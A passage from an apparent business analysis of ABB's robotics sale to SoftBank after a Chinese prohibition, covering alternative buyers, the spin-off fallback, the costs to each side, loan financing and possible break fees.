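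Another buyer might meet less resistance in Beijing. But a purchase by a competitor such as Fanuc, Yaskawa or Kuka would combine two of the world's leading robot makers, and competition authorities would examine it closely. Officials in Beijing might welcome a bid from Kuka's Chinese owner, Midea, but Western governments would probably object to Midea buying a second European robot maker.

An engineering company or investment fund without a robot business would avoid most of the competition problem, but it might not pay SoftBank's price, since SoftBank was also buying a place in physical AI. At 12 times EBITDA, the whole division would sell for about $3.8 billion. ABB could get the same amount from SoftBank for the part outside China and still have the Chinese business to sell. ABB may also have promised not to negotiate with other buyers while its agreement with SoftBank is in force, as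 sellers often do.

The original spin-off plan is a more attractive fallback. Under that plan, ABB would have given all the shares in the robotics business to its own shareholders in proportion to their holdings. The shares were to start trading in the second quarter of 2026, after a vote at the annual general meeting. Because the business would have had no new controlling owner, the plan would probably have been much easier to reconcile with China's security rules.

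Much of the work done for the SoftBank sale would also help with a listing, since a listed company needs its own staff, contracts and accounts. But ABB's shareholders would have to approve the plan, and ABB would receive no sale proceeds. SoftBank could later buy shares on the stock exchange, although a stake large enough for influence could trigger another review by the Security Review Office.

ABB could also keep the business, but its management has argued for more than a year that robotics does not belong in the group. When it announced the spin-off, ABB cited "limited business and technology synergies" with its other divisions. ABB's *Chairman's Letter* says a division should create more value within ABB than it would under another owner, and counts joining a leading AI and software company among the advantages of the sale to SoftBank. Bloomberg also reported in 2025 that ABB wanted to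 concentrate on more profitable areas such as electrification, which benefits from spending on AI data centres.

ABB has already dismantled some of the management above the robotics division. It dissolved the business area that included robotics and announced that the area's head, Sami Atiya, would leave by the end of 2026 after advising on the separation. The division still has its own president and runs its own operations, so ABB can hold it while looking for a solution. But customers and engineers may leave while they wait to learn who will own the business.

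### What delay or failure would cost ABB

ABB expected the sale to bring in about $5.3 billion in cash after transaction costs, and an accounting gain of about $2.4 billion before tax. Separation costs and taxes would apparently come on top of the transaction costs. If so, ABB would keep about $4.6 billion to $4.7 billion. It has presumably already paid some of the separation costs and taxes.

ABB can manage without the money for now. In the first nine months of 2026 it generated $3.7 billion in free cash flow, the cash left after investment in its operations, according to its quarterly statement on BÖRSE ONLINE. Its third-quarter operating profit was about $2 billion, seven times what robotics earned in all of 2024. If ABB sold SoftBank the business outside China and kept the rest, the $1.6 billion it wouldn't receive would equal about four months of free cash flow.

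ABB may have to borrow more for its purchase of Rotork if the money from the robotics sale does not arrive. Borrowing $5.3 billion at 4% interest would cost $212 million a year, but ABB would still own a business that made an operating profit of $277 million in 2024. A year's delay might therefore cost ABB very little in financing terms.

The division's recent cash flow is less reassuring. ABB reports robotics under discontinued operations, a category for businesses that a company is selling or has sold. Cash flow figures in the statement on BÖRSE ONLINE imply that these operations used about $160 million in the first nine months of 2026, after bringing in about $260 million a year earlier. Separation costs and taxes may explain much of the change, and the category can include remnants of older sales. Even so, ABB cannot count on robotics to produce as much cash as before while it waits.

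ABB also has "stranded" corporate costs that a sale would not remove. These are overheads, such as shared offices and administration, that remain after the business they supported is gone. ABB's *Q1 2026 financial information* (2026) lists $26 million of them for the quarter. At that rate, ABB will have to cut or absorb about $100 million a year.

### What it would mean for SoftBank

Without ABB Robotics, SoftBank would still own stakes in companies that make robot software and warehouse systems, but it would lack a large manufacturer of industrial robot arms with customers around the world. Buying the business without its Chinese part would give SoftBank the factories in Sweden and the United States, about 70% of the sales and access to customers outside China, but no direct position in the world's largest robot market. The separated Chinese company might also become a competitor with much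 of the same technology.

SoftBank could pursue some of its plans without owning ABB Robotics. Skild AI, for example, could license its models for use on ABB's robots and ask individual customers for data. This would be much easier to arrange than a takeover, but SoftBank could not direct ABB's research or decide what its robots record.

The prohibition came at a difficult time for SoftBank, which had lost $7 billion from July to September 2026, more than the price of ABB Robotics. That loss may include falls in the value of assets SoftBank still holds, so the company did not necessarily lose $7 billion in cash. But SoftBank also had to pay for its growing investment in OpenAI, and abandoning the ABB purchase would save it several billion dollars.

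SoftBank's bank financing for the purchase included term loans of €825 million and $800 million and a €293 million credit line it could draw on as needed, according to Morrison Foerster's *MoFo Advises SoftBank on US$1.8 Billion Equiv. Senior Term Loan Financing* (2026). SoftBank would therefore have needed about $3.6 billion of the original price from other sources.

A smaller purchase would probably require new terms from the banks. The term loans equal about 5.6 times the whole division's EBITDA. If the Chinese business accounted for 30% of that EBITDA, the same loans would equal about eight times what remained. Lenders who expected the robotics business to repay them would want a smaller loan or a higher interest rate. To keep the original ratio, SoftBank could borrow only about $1.2 billion.

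How long the companies can negotiate depends partly on their contract. Purchase agreements often set an end date, after which either side can withdraw if regulators have not approved the sale. The announcements by ABB and SoftBank Group give only an expected closing in mid-to-late 2026, so the end of December is not necessarily a deadline. Even if it is, the companies can agree to extend the contract.

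Neither announcement mentions a break fee, the payment that one side may owe if a sale fails. Such fees can be large when a buyer takes on the risk of a regulatory refusal. Qualcomm paid NXP $2 billion, about 4.5% of the purchase price, after China failed to approve their deal, and Intel paid Tower $353 million, about 6.5%. A fee in that range would cost SoftBank roughly $240 million to $350 million, which might be enough to make it try a carve-out before giving up.
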